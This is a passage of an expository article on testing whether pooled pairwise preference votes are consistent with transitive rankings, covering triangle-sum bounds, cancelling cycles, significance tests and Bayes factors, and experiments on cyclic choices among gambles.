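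Preferences can also drift while researchers collect the votes. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives the example of a person choosing among five gambles, from a 46% chance of $22.40 (A) to a 29% chance of $28 (E). At first, the person gives probability enough weight to rank the gambles A-B-C-D-E. As they gradually give it less weight, they come to prefer the larger prizes, until their ranking is E-D-C-B-A.

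This person has a transitive ranking at every point. But suppose researchers collect the votes on A versus B and B versus C in an early batch and the votes on C versus A in a late one. If all the raters change in this way, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A every time, and the triangle sum is again 3. If each batch had contained all three pairs in equal numbers, the pooled votes would have been an ordinary mix of rankings. Researchers disagree about how much participants' preferences drift in real experiments.

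### Opposite cycles cancel

A pass does not show that the raters are transitive, because a crowd made up entirely of cyclic raters can also pass. For example, two equal groups with opposite cycles produce a pooled preference of 1/2 on every pair. More generally, if a share c of the raters follow the forward cycle and the rest follow the reverse cycle, the triangle sum is 3c, so the crowd passes whenever c is between one third and two thirds.

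Birnbaum constructs a pair of examples in which someone judges three pairs 100 times:

| | Response patterns | A over B | B over C | C over A | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 33 A-B-C, 33 C-A-B, 34 B-C-A | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| Example 2 | 66 forward cycles, 34 reverse cycles | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.98 |

The two examples have nearly identical rates and both pass, although every pattern is transitive in the first and none is in the second. A third example combines forward cycles with the ranking A-C-B. Birnbaum's table lists 66 cycles and 34 rankings, which would give a triangle sum of 2.32 and clearly fail. The printed rates instead match an even split, which gives a sum of 2 and passes. The example therefore still shows that rates can pass when half of all patterns are cyclic.

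For three options, one can work out how many cycles a set of rates could hide. The forward cycle can't be more common than the smallest of p(1,2), p(2,3) and p(3,1), because it includes all three choices. The reverse cycle includes none of them, so its share is at most 1 minus the largest rate. Both shares can reach their maximum at once, which gives

$$\text{largest possible share of cyclic patterns} = 1 - (\text{largest rate} - \text{smallest rate})$$

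Even data that fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly leave a lot of room. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, p(1,2) and p(2,3) are 2/3 and p(3,1) is 1/5, so up to 8/15 of the patterns, or 53%, could be cyclic. Three very different crowds of 15 would produce these rates:

| Crowd | What its 15 members do |
|---|---|
| Identical noisy raters | All follow the same Bradley-Terry model |
| Error-free raters who disagree | 8 rank 1-2-3, 2 rank 1-3-2, 2 rank 2-1-3, 3 rank 3-2-1 |
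| Mostly cyclic raters | 3 follow the forward cycle, 5 follow the reverse cycle, 7 rank 1-2-3 |

More votes would not help to tell these crowds apart, since even their exact rates are the same. Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2021), in *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone’s Individual Preferences*, make this argument about theories of decision-making in general. A population whose members all satisfy one theory may collectively appear to satisfy a competing theory, or a different version of the same theory with different practical implications. Chen and colleagues point out that such errors cannot be detected or repaired with large samples, high-quality data or replications. They consider it a serious problem that researchers still routinely test theories of individual choice on pooled data.

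### How much inconsistency a pass can hide

Economists have studied the same problem for choices from larger menus. *Irrational Random Utility Models* (Caliari and Petri, 2024) illustrates it with diners who choose among chicken, steak and frogs' legs. All of them rank frogs' legs last, half prefer chicken to steak, and the other half prefer steak to chicken. Two equal groups of inconsistent diners could produce the same restaurant records. One group picks chicken over steak but switches to steak when frogs' legs are also on the menu, and the other group does the reverse. Half of the diners still order chicken and half order steak, with or without frogs' legs on the menu.

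In this example, an entirely inconsistent population can produce the same records only if the original diners are evenly split between chicken and steak. If 51% prefer chicken and 49% prefer steak, at least 2% of any population that produces the same records must be consistent. More varied preferences allow more inconsistent diners. If no ranking belongs to more than a quarter of a consistent population, a population with no consistent members could produce the same choices. Caliari and Petri also derive the largest share of inconsistent people that a set of choice rates allows. That share is above zero whenever every option is sometimes chosen from every menu, as in the Bradley-Terry model's extension to larger menus.

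These results assume that the data include choices from every pair and every set of three options. With pairs alone, only a cycle can reveal inconsistency. For three options, the formula above shows that a crowd with no transitive patterns must have the same rate for all three steps of the cycle, as in Birnbaum's second example.

It also matters whether people make the same mistake or opposite ones. Suppose the consistent diners are evenly divided among the six rankings. Caliari and Petri calculate that if the other diners make up no more than one seventh of the population, they can choose in any way without causing a failure. If they make two opposite mistakes and neither is more than twice as common as the other, their share can rise to one third. If the two mistakes are equally common, everyone can be inconsistent without causing a failure.

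For pairs, raters who are evenly divided among the six rankings have a triangle sum of 1.5. If a share x of the crowd instead follows the forward cycle, the sum is 1.5 + 1.5x, which stays within the limit until x exceeds one third. So the test can fail to detect inconsistent raters who make up a third of the crowd, even when they all follow the cycle in the same direction.

With shopping data too, a population can pass even if no preference order can explain the choices of half its members, as Im and Rehbeck show in *Non-rationalizable Individuals, Stochastic Rationalizability, and Sampling*. They consider shoppers who choose between two goods at two sets of prices. A shopper is inconsistent if they buy one bundle at the first prices and another at the second, although they could have afforded both bundles each time. In a version that Caliari and Petri discuss, at each set of prices, half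 of the purchases fall on each side of the point where the two budget lines cross. These purchases could come from a population with no inconsistent shoppers or from one in which half are inconsistent.

A pass still rules out a crowd in which more than two thirds of the response patterns are the same cycle, and rates close to 0 or 1 can rule out much more. If 95% of votes favor 1 over 2, 95% favor 2 over 3 and 95% favor 1 over 3, at most 10% of the patterns can be cyclic. That limit comes almost entirely from the near-unanimous votes rather than from the pass.

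### Data that would separate the explanations

Birnbaum argues that researchers should analyze response patterns instead of the rates for separate pairs. He illustrates this with invented data in which a person judges each of three pairs 200 times. The triangle sum is 1.99, so the rates pass. But 82 of the 200 patterns are cyclic, and in 71 of these the person chose A over B, B over C and C over A.

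Noise could produce these cycles, so Birnbaum fits a "true and error" model, which assumes that a person has one true set of preferences, possibly cyclic, during each block of questions. Each answer has some chance of being wrong, and this error rate can differ between pairs. In the best fit, the person's true preferences follow the cycle in 66% of blocks and the ranking A-C-B in the other 34%, with error rates of about 20%. The chi-square value, which measures how far the predictions are from the data, is 0.10 for this fit. When Birnbaum allows only transitive true preferences, the lowest value is 32.8. The response patterns therefore show a cyclic preference that can't be seen in the pooled rates.

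Asking a rater the same question twice helps measure their errors. If their true preference stays the same and they err independently at rate e, their two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so an 18% reversal rate implies a 10% error rate. The rater with rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 would reverse 18% of repeated answers on the two easy pairs and 48% on the hard one. Raters with fixed cyclic preferences and few errors would seldom reverse an answer and would repeat the same cycle each time. If preferences drift, reversals should become more common as the time between the two questions increases.

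For exact pooled rates, the main possibilities are:

| Observation | Explanations that fit | Extra data that would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| S between 1 and 2, no majority cycle | A shared ranking with errors; different rankings; opposite cycles that cancel | All three pairs from the same raters, asked at least twice |
| S between 1 and 2, with a majority cycle | Different rankings, with or without errors; cyclic preferences. A shared ranking with errors below one half does not fit | Complete response patterns from each rater |
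| S from 1/2 up to 1, or above 2 and up to 5/2 | Errors that vary by pair; cyclic preferences; non-random assignment; order effects; drift between batches | Repeated questions, to compare reversal rates across pairs; a new round with random assignment, random screen positions and all pairs in every batch |
| S below 1/2 or above 5/2 | Cyclic preferences; a pair that misleads most raters; non-random assignment; order effects; drift. Errors below one half do not fit, even if they vary by pair | The same new round, then complete patterns from raters who judge every pair twice |
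| Seven or more options, every set of three passes, but no mix of rankings fits | Noisy raters who confuse nearby options but not distant ones, as well as the explanations for a failure with three options | Repeated questions on near and distant pairs, to see how quickly reversals decline with distance |

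## Deciding from a finite number of votes

Observed vote shares differ by chance from the pooled choice probabilities, so shares just outside the polytope may come from a crowd whose probabilities lie inside it. Suppose a researcher picks three options before seeing any votes, then collects 100 independent votes on each pair. If 75 votes favor option 1 over 2, 72 favor 2 over 3, and 68 favor 3 over 1, the triangle sum S is 2.15, above the limit of 2.

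A share p based on n independent votes has a variance of p(1−p)/n, and the variances of independent shares add up. The standard error of S is therefore

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times 0.25+0.72\times 0.28+0.68\times 0.32}{100}}\approx 0.078$$

The observed sum is 1.93 standard errors above the upper limit of 2. If the true sum were exactly 2, a result at least this high would occur about 3% of the time, and less often if the true sum were lower, so the one-sided p-value is about 0.03. It doesn't need doubling to allow for the lower limit of 1, because a crowd with a true sum near 2 almost never produces an observed sum below 1.

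With 40 votes per pair, splits of 30, 29 and 27 give the same sum, but the standard error is about 0.123 and the p-value about 0.11, which is inconclusive. The sum would have to reach about 2.20 to be significant at the 5% level. To have an 80% chance of detecting a crowd whose true sum is 2.15, a researcher needs roughly 170 votes per pair.

### When the same raters answer several questions

If the same 100 people judge all three pairs, the shares are no longer independent. Each person's response pattern contains zero, one, two or three of the choices "1 over 2", "2 over 3" and "3 over 1". The standard error of S is the standard deviation of this count divided by the square root of 100. It can be much smaller or larger than 0.078, even with the same three shares:

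| Who voted | Standard error of S | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 raters: 15 forward cycles, 32 rank 1-2-3, 25 rank 2-3-1, 28 rank 3-1-2 | 0.036 | 0.00001 |
| 300 raters, each judging one pair | 0.078 | 0.03 |
| 100 raters: 68 forward cycles, 25 reverse cycles, 4 rank 1-2-3, 3 rank 1-3-2 | 0.130 | 0.12 |

The evidence against the crowd in the bottom row is the weakest, even though 93 of its 100 patterns are cyclic, because opposite cycles make the sum more variable. If every rater answers every pair and follows a ranking without errors, the observed shares lie in the polytope in every sample.

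The standard error is usually larger when the same people vote repeatedly on a pair than when every vote is independent. If the 100 votes on each pair came from only ten people who always repeated their first answer, with a different ten for each pair, the standard error would be about 0.25. Each pair's 100 votes would then provide only as much evidence as ten independent votes. Researchers can account for this by resampling raters instead of single votes, which keeps each person's answers together.

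Public data sets sometimes omit the rater identifiers that this requires. Si shows that one can then treat every vote as coming from a different person if each rater judges each pair at most once and preferences on any two pairs judged by the same people are uncorrelated across the population. Si calls the second condition rather strong, especially for pairs that share an option, though small correlations cause only small distortions.

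### Why edges and corners cause trouble

A single triangle sum is easy to test because only one limit matters. With more options, the true rates may lie where several faces of the polytope meet, and their location affects how far outside the observed shares are likely to fall. If the true rates are well inside, large samples almost never fall outside. If they are in the middle of a face, about half of samples do. At an edge or corner, a sample can cross any of several faces, so it falls outside at least half the time and often more. These changes are abrupt, so a critical value that is right for the middle of a face is too low for a corner next to it.

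The bootstrap is the usual tool for awkward distributions. It repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data and uses their spread to estimate the sampling error. It fails here because it treats the observed shares as the true rates. When the true rates lie at a corner, the observed shares will by chance be closer to some of the faces that meet there than to others. Resamples then seldom cross the more distant faces, and the critical value can be too low. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because the distance from the observed shares to each face shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error.

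### Likelihood ratios with order constraints

One remedy is to compare how well the votes can be fitted with and without the constraints. The statistic G² is twice the difference between the log-likelihood of the votes at the observed shares and their highest log-likelihood within the polytope. For the 100-vote example, the best-fitting rates in the polytope are about 0.703, 0.670 and 0.627, and G² is about 3.5.

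When the true rates lie on a face of the polytope, about half of all samples fall inside it and have a G² of zero. The correct p-value is therefore half the 0.06 given by the standard chi-square table with one degree of freedom, or 0.03, which agrees with the simpler calculation.

Where several faces meet, the reference distribution is a weighted mix of chi-square distributions with different degrees of freedom, called a chi-bar-squared distribution. The weights depend on the angles between the faces and on the sampling error. The 5% critical value is 2.71 for a single face, 4.23 where two faces meet at right angles and 6.50 where four do. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* applies this method to people who chose repeatedly among five gambles. For one participant, whose best fit lay on a single face, a G² of 2.87 gave a p-value of 0.05. Another participant's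 best fit lay where three faces meet, and the p-value was higher, at 0.12, even though G² was larger, at 3.64.

The method requires a list of the polytope's inequalities, so it works for at most seven options. It also treats the votes on different pairs as independent, which leaves ten free parameters for five options. A model of complete response patterns would have 1,023, far too many to estimate in most experiments. Researchers often check the inequalities first and compute a p-value only if the shares violate one. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* uses the program QTEST to do this for people who judged each pair of five items 15 times.

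### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by how probable each makes the observed votes. To compare the polytope with unrestricted rates, one can calculate

$$\text{Bayes factor} = \frac{\text{probability that the rates lie in the polytope, given the votes}}{\text{probability that they lie in it before any votes}}$$

If every combination of rates is equally likely beforehand, the denominator is the share of the cube that the polytope fills, which is 2/3 for three options. With the 100 votes per pair above, the numerator is about 0.04, so the Bayes factor is about 0.06, or 16 to 1 in favor of unrestricted rates. With 40 votes per pair, the odds in favor of unrestricted rates are only about 4 to 1.

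*Evaluating Manifest Monotonicity Using Bayes Factors* describes the method as balancing a hypothesis's fit against its complexity. A hypothesis that allows almost any data gets little support when the data agree with it. The R package *Multibridge* evaluates hypotheses of this kind and cites mixtures of preference orders as an example. The Bayes factor avoids the problem of edges and corners, but it depends on the prior. A uniform prior makes near-unanimous votes as likely as even splits, which may be unrealistic for a given set of options.

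### Testing without a list of inequalities

In *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, Kitamura and Stoye (2016) developed a test that needs only the corners of the polytope. They designed it for consumer spending, where each corner is a type of rational shopper, but they point out that the linear ordering polytope poses the same problem. The test measures the distance from the observed shares to the nearest mix of types. To find a critical value, it resamples around a nearby mix that gives every type at least a small weight. This adjustment treats the observed shares as lying on any face they nearly reach, so the test doesn't miss those faces.

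Kitamura and Stoye found spending patterns in British household data that fell outside the set rational shoppers could produce, but the violation was not statistically significant. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (Youmbi, 2024) later used their tools on the same survey and reported evidence against transitive preferences.

Si instead adapts the numerical delta method, which Hong and Li published in 2018, to pooled pairwise votes. The test statistic is the distance from the observed shares to the polytope Q, multiplied by the square root of the number of raters N:

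$$T_N=\sqrt{N}\;\phi(\hat p), \qquad \phi(\hat p)=\min_{q\in Q}\lVert \hat p-q\rVert$$

If a rater judges a pair more than once, Si first averages that rater's answers. The pooled share is then the mean of these averages, so everyone who judged the pair counts equally.

Si assumes that the raters are a random sample from a population in which each person has their own choice probabilities. The test also requires that the pairs each rater sees, and how often each pair comes up, be assigned at random. A rater's answers to the same question may be fresh decisions, repetitions or anything in between. But given the rater's probabilities, answers to different pairs must be independent.

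The critical value comes from four steps:

1. Draw N raters with replacement, keeping each rater's answers together, and compute the new pooled shares p*.
2. Calculate the sampling noise, Z = √N (p* − p̂).
3. Move the observed shares by ε times this noise, and record the change in their distance to the polytope, divided by ε: [φ(p̂ + εZ) − φ(p̂)]/ε.
4. Repeat this many times. Reject the polytope at the 5% level if T_N exceeds the 95th percentile of the recorded values.

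With ε = 1/√N, this would be the ordinary bootstrap. Si uses larger steps, N^(−1/3) or N^(−1/6), which for 100 raters are 0.22 and 0.46, compared with 0.10 for the bootstrap. Larger steps can reach faces that ordinary resamples miss, and because the polytope is convex, larger steps never lower the critical value. Si proves that in large samples the rate of false rejections is at most 5% wherever in the polytope the true rates lie. Subsampling, an alternative that recomputes the statistic on small parts of the data, is valid at each single point, but Si could not establish that it has this stronger property.

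### How often the test detects a violation

Si simulated crowds of 100, 200 and 500 people choosing among three options. Each person judged ten randomly drawn pairs, so 100 people gave about 333 votes per pair. Their individual probabilities varied around the population average with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives the share of 5,000 simulations in which the test rejected the polytope, using the smaller of the two step sizes:

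| True S | Fresh decisions: 100 people | 200 | 500 | Exact repetitions: 100 people | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.97 | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 5.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| 2.03 | 14.7% | 21.4% | 37.1% | 11.9% | 16.7% | 26.3% |
| 2.06 | 31.9% | 49.5% | 82.8% | 24.5% | 37.0% | 65.2% |
| 2.12 | 75.7% | 95.0% | 100% | 59.0% | 83.6% | 99.4% |
| 2.24 | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |

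On the boundary, the test rejects close to 5% of the time, as it should. It reliably detects a sum of 2.24 but usually misses one of 2.03, even with 500 people. Exact repetitions reduce its power because a repeated answer adds no information. The larger step size gave nearly the same results.

(Si labels the crowds by a number d, with S = 2 + 3d. The notes under the paper's tables describe positive values of d as inside the polytope, but the main text, the listed rates and the rejection rates all show that they are outside.)

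All these crowds lie on a line through the center of a face, so the simulations don't show how well the test performs near edges and corners, the regions that motivated the test. The only assurance for those regions is Si's theorem about large samples.

### Thousands of triples, and triples chosen afterwards

Twenty options contain 1,140 triples. If a researcher tests each one at the 5% level, up to 57 could fail by chance on average. These failures tend to cluster, because each pair belongs to 18 triples and a chance error in its vote share affects all of them. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which limits the chance of even one false rejection to 5%. But a triple then fails only if its p-value is below about 0.00004, which with 100 votes per pair means a sum above about 2.31.

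Testing the whole polytope at once avoids the correction for multiple tests, but a rejection doesn't show which triples are responsible. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* recommends joint tests because testing one hypothesis with many separate tests produces too many false positives.

Choosing a triple because its observed sum is high causes the same problem, even if the researcher runs only one test. The p-value of 0.03 for a sum of 2.15 is valid only if the triple was fixed in advance. If 100 non-overlapping triples all had a true sum of exactly 2, the chance that at least one would show 2.15 or more would be over 90%. Selecting options that seem likely to produce a cycle doesn't distort the p-value if it is done before collecting any votes, but the result then applies only to options of that kind.

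Sample splitting lets a researcher search freely and still run a fair test. Si uses half the votes to find sets of options whose shares lie outside the polytope, then tests only those sets on the other half. Testing on fewer votes increases the standard error. With 100 votes per pair, each half has 50, and a sum of 2.15 in the second half would give a p-value of about 0.09, compared with 0.03 for the same sum from all 100 votes.

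Splitting the votes corrects for the selection but not for the number of tests that remain. If the search finds 200 sets, as many as ten could still fail by chance in the second half. The split should also be by rater, because a person whose votes are in both halves can produce the same quirk in both.

### Ties

Forced-choice votes don't show ties, because someone who can't separate two options must still pick one, perhaps at random. If a rater has transitive strict preferences and flips a fair coin for all other pairs, their rates lie inside the polytope with up to five options, but can fall outside it with six. For example, one person could produce the rates in the earlier fence example by strictly preferring each b to the two a's that aren't its partner and flipping a coin for every remaining pair. These strict preferences are transitive, but no mix of complete rankings produces these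 rates.

If raters may report ties, the analyst has to decide how to count them. Suppose each of three equal groups of raters sees a clear difference in only one pair. The first group prefers 1 to 2, the second prefers 2 to 3, and the third prefers 3 to 1. Dropping the ties leaves unanimous votes around the cycle, because each pair's votes then come from a different group. The triangle sum is 3, which fails the test. Counting each tie as half a vote for each option gives rates of 2/3 and a sum of 2, which passes.

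### Failing to reject is not evidence of membership

When the observed shares fall inside the polytope, *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* calls the result a perfect fit that needs no further testing. Such shares give no grounds for rejecting transitivity, but the true rates may still lie outside the polytope. With 40 votes per pair, a crowd with a true sum of 2.15 would have an observed sum of 2 or less in about 11% of samples.

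A nonsignificant violation is just as ambiguous. In the 40-vote example, the 95% confidence interval for S runs from about 1.91 to 2.39. Every rater could be transitive if S is at the lower end, but at least 39% of the crowd's response patterns would have to be cyclic if S is at the upper end.

To show that a crowd lies inside the polytope, one has to take "outside" as the null hypothesis and reject it. With 100 votes per pair and three similar shares, the observed sum would have to be about 1.86 or lower. With five options, the shares would have to satisfy all 20 triangle inequalities by a similar margin. One could not show this for Condorcet's three groups with any number of votes, because their true sum is exactly 2.

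A Bayes factor can directly favor membership in the polytope, but the larger the polytope, the weaker the maximum support. If all combinations of rates are equally likely beforehand, even perfect data can favor the polytope over unrestricted rates by at most 1.5 to 1 for three options. For five options, the polytope fills about 5% of the space, so the limit is about 20 to 1.

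## Experiments that ask the same person repeatedly

Pooled votes cannot show how often individual raters choose in cycles, no matter how many there are. Repeated choices by the same person are more informative, and psychologists have collected them for decades, nearly always by asking people to choose between gambles.

### Tversky's five gambles

Early experiments found no significant violations of weak stochastic transitivity. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, therefore designed gambles to produce them:

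| Gamble | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $4.25 | $4.00 |
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |

Participants saw each prize as a number but the chance of winning it only as the black part of a disc, so neighboring chances looked alike. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and take the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the difference was large. Someone who does this picks a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a.

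After a preliminary test of 18 Harvard undergraduates, Tversky kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each judged every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in. Six of the eight had majority choices that formed a cycle, always in the predicted direction, and the violation was significant for five by Tversky's test. In an interview afterwards, participant 4 described following almost exactly the rule Tversky had in mind. When asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, he said he did not think so but was not sure.

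Tversky's significance tests used the ordinary chi-square distribution, which is wrong for inequality constraints. Regenwetter and colleagues report that when Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985, only one person's violation remained significant. They also found more than 600 papers from the 20 years before their own that cited Tversky, but fewer than 25 that cited the correction.

Regenwetter and colleagues then tested whether a mix of rankings could explain each person's choices. Six of the eight people had choice shares outside the linear ordering polytope, but only participant 3's were significantly outside. This person picked a over d in 60% of choices, d over e in 100% and e over a in 75%, which gives a triangle sum of 2.35.

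Participant 4, who had described a cyclic rule, was not significantly outside (p = 0.25). His highest triangle sum was 2.15, from picking c over d in 70% of choices, d over e in 85% and e over c in 60%. With 20 independent choices per pair, the standard error of this sum is about 0.17, so 2.15 is less than one standard error above the limit of 2. The result is therefore compatible with the rule he described.

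### Eighteen people without screening

Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalyzed two studies that had collected many choices from individuals without selecting them for signs of cycles. None of five people in one study was significantly outside the polytope, but four of 12 birds in the other were.

Their own experiment used 18 unscreened undergraduates and three sets of five gambles. The first set was Tversky's, with prizes adjusted for inflation. In the second, every gamble was worth $8.80 on average, and in the third, the prizes were goods such as coffees or movie rentals. Each person judged every pair within a set 20 times and made 818 choices in total, including practice rounds and unrelated gambles.

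Four people fell outside the polytope on the first set and eight on the second, but only one violation in each set was significant. No violation on the third set was significant. Two significant results among 54 are fewer than one would expect by chance at the 5% level, and Regenwetter and colleagues concluded that there was little evidence of intransitive preferences. However, both results came from the same person, and both had p-values below 0.01. That is very unlikely to happen by chance, so this person probably did choose in a way that no mix of rankings can explain.

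Counting cycles would have suggested a different conclusion. Regenwetter and colleagues grouped each person's first answers to the ten pairs, then the second answers, and so on, and checked the 200 resulting triples for cycles. The person who failed twice had 29 cyclic triples in one set and 46 in the other. Another person had 55 but no significant violation. Flipping a coin for every choice would produce about 50, even though choice probabilities of one half lie at the center of the polytope.

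To estimate the power of their test, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated people using 1,000 sets of choice probabilities drawn at random from outside the polytope. The test rejected 76.6% of them. But random probabilities are often far outside, and the test would miss most people who are only slightly outside. For example, if someone's true triangle sum is 2.15, a researcher who collects 20 choices per pair has only about a 20% chance of getting a significant result, even when testing just that triple.

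### The dispute over independent answers

The p-values in this experiment rest on the assumption that a person's 20 answers to a question are independent draws from one fixed mix of rankings. Birnbaum objected that real answers are neither independent nor identically distributed. He compared every pair of rounds for each of the 18 participants, and for 15 of them, answers tended to agree less the further apart the rounds were. If preferences had not drifted, the probability of a result this lopsided would have been about 0.004. In another experiment, a few people followed one ranking perfectly for at least two rounds and later followed its exact reverse for at least two.

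Regenwetter and colleagues had put unrelated gambles between repetitions to make the answers independent. Birnbaum doubted that three such gambles, or even 75, would be enough, and argued that researchers should test for independence instead of assuming it.

In 2013, Cha, Regenwetter and three colleagues replied to Birnbaum. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) describes and rejects their arguments. They defended independence as an acceptable assumption for their data, and argued that Birnbaum's own model either assumes independent answers or can't be tested. They also said that the p-values from his tests of independence were unknown. According to their simulations, a p-value of 0.05 by his method should have been 0.047. Birnbaum answers that if his method gives p-values that are slightly too high, the evidence against independence is even stronger.

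The dispute matters because drifting preferences undermine the calculation of how far outside the polytope a transitive person's shares could fall by chance.

### Estimating errors from repeated questions

Birnbaum also applies his true-and-error model to groups of people. Suppose that a share p of them truly prefer the safer of two gambles, and that everyone errs independently at rate e on this pair. If they answer twice without changing their minds, then

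$$P(\text{safer both times}) = p(1-e)^2 + (1-p)e^2$$

The first term covers people who prefer the safer gamble and make no errors, and the second covers people who prefer the riskier one and make two errors. A person's two answers are therefore correlated even though the errors are not.

Birnbaum and Gutierrez asked 327 people twice about gambles like Tversky's, with prizes 100 times larger. For one pair, the results were:

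| | Safer both times | Riskier both times | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 181 | 75 | 71 |
| Expected if the two answers were independent | 143 | 37 | 146 |
| True-and-error model with p = 0.72 and e = 0.12 | 184 | 74 | 69 |

The answers here are far from independent, mainly because people differ in what they prefer. The table is therefore stronger evidence against treating a crowd's answers as independent than against treating one person's answers that way.

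With a single pair, the model is hard to refute. It mainly predicts that people switch from the safer gamble to the riskier one as often as the reverse, and the numbers were 40 and 31, a difference well within chance. Three pairs give a much better test. If people answer each pair twice, there are 64 possible combinations of answers. The model has to predict how often each one occurs from three error rates and the shares of the eight possible true patterns, two of which are cycles. If the model fits much worse when it leaves out the cycles, errors alone can't explain the cyclic answers.

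For one set of three gambles in the experiment with 327 people, the model's estimate of the share with truly cyclic preferences was about 1%. So Birnbaum and his opponents largely agree about Tversky's gambles, though they disagree about method. But Birnbaum suspects that a few of Tversky's participants really did have cyclic preferences.

He also points to a participant in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues who chose the larger prize in 80%, 85% and 90% of choices between neighboring gambles, but the better chance of winning in 80% of choices between the two ends of the chain. These rates add up to 3.35, but they could add up to at most 3 if every answer followed a ranking, because a ranking can include at most three of the four steps in a cycle. The participant gave all four of these answers in 12 of 20 rounds. Yet the polytope test gave a p-value of 0.09.

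### Eleven triples designed to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018) had more success in producing cycles. They gave 100 people 11 sets of three gambles, such as these, in which each amount in pounds is equally likely:

- X: 15, 15 or 3
- Y: 10, 10 or 10
- Z: 27, 5 or 5

If the gambles are played separately, X pays more than Y with probability 2/3, Y pays more than Z with probability 2/3, and Z pays more than X with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the gamble that is more likely to pay more therefore chooses in a cycle: X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Each participant answered every question twice and ranked the three gambles in between.

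Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, prints the full response patterns for this triple. They give the following rates:

| | Y over X | Z over Y | X over Z | Triangle sum | People with this cycle | People with the reverse cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 77% | 75% | 85% | 2.37 | 59 | 0 |
| Second round | 66% | 50% | 59% | 1.75 | 39 | 18 |

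More than half of the response patterns are cyclic in both rounds, but the first round fails the triangle inequality and the second passes easily. In the second round, cycles in the two directions partly cancel. Most of the cycles run opposite to the direction that picking the more likely winner would produce.

Some of these patterns may be errors, but 26 people gave the same cycle both times. The true-and-error model estimates that 51% of people truly had this cyclic preference. However, the model fits this triple poorly because it can't explain why 33 people abandoned the cycle in the second round while only 13 took it up. Perhaps this happened because people had ranked the gambles between the two rounds.

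Two other triples provide better evidence because the model fits them well. The estimated share of people with the same cycle is 34% for one (95% confidence interval 19–52%) and 38% for the other (24–59%). Across all 11 triples, the average is 18% for this cycle and 11% for the reverse, though the evidence for the reverse is much weaker.

To learn whether a few people are always cyclic or many are cyclic some of the time, Birnbaum gave the four triples with the most cycles to 22 undergraduates. They answered each question twice in each of 30 short sessions. Seven of the 22 had significantly cyclic preferences in at least some sessions. One was estimated to follow a cycle about 95% of the time, and another only 8%. Overall, about 14% of true patterns were cyclic.

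Three of these seven people satisfied the triangle inequalities. One of the three gave the same cycle every time in the last eight sessions, after mostly giving other patterns in the previous 21. This person's triangle sums, pooled over all sessions, were between 1.52 and 1.78.

### Response times

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use the time each choice takes to separate noise from cyclic preferences. People usually choose faster when they strongly prefer one option. The researchers model each choice as the person's strength of preference plus noise that averages zero. The sign of the total determines which option the person chooses, and the choice is faster the further the total is from zero.

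In this model, someone can choose x most of the time and still prefer y on average, if the choices of x are slow and the choices of y are fast. To infer a preference for x, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues require that x be at least level with y at every time limit t:

$$p(x,y)\,F_x(t) \;\ge\; p(y,x)\,F_y(t)$$

Here F_x(t) is the share of x choices that took no longer than t, and F_y(t) is the same share for y choices. If the condition holds, strong signals for x are at least as common as equally strong signals for y, so the average signal can't favor y, whatever the shape of the noise.

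Suppose a person switches equally often between Condorcet's three rankings, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, with equal steps in value between neighbors. This person picks A over B two thirds of the time, always when the two are neighbors in the current ranking. The person picks B over A when B is at the top and A at the bottom, so those choices should be faster. The method would then not infer a preference for A over B, and it would not report a cycle.

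Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing data sets. In the first, 60 people each made 960 choices between gambles. In the second, 30 people in a brain scanner judged ten pairs of gambles 20 times each. The method could establish every preference along only 21% of the potential cycles in the first data set and 54% in the second. Of these, an average of 19% per person were actual cycles in the first data set and 14% in the second. These percentages are shares of potential cycles among up to five gambles, not shares of people.

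Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) add a simpler check in a newer version of *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*. If noise produced most majority cycles, those cycles should usually include some slow choices. But 54% of the cycles in the first data set and 90% in the second consisted entirely of choices faster than the person's median.

The researchers conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain the cycles they identified. This conclusion depends on the assumed link between speed and strength of preference. Someone who switches between rankings but is equally fast on every pair would look cyclic under this method. Jim's advisor might be an example, if she can tell at a glance which of two meeting places is closer.

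### How common cyclic raters may be

Most of the evidence suggests that few people have cyclic preferences over gambles like Tversky's, though the response-time results suggest the number is higher. For Butler and Pogrebna's gambles, perhaps a third of people have cyclic preferences at least some of the time, but most of their choices still follow a ranking.

Cycles at this rate could easily go undetected in pooled votes. In Birnbaum's experiment with 22 people, 9% of true patterns followed one cycle and 5% the other. The bound derived earlier limits the triangle sum of a crowd with these shares to 2 + 0.09 − 2 × 0.05 = 1.99. If nobody made errors, such a crowd would pass the test no matter how the other 86% ranked the options.

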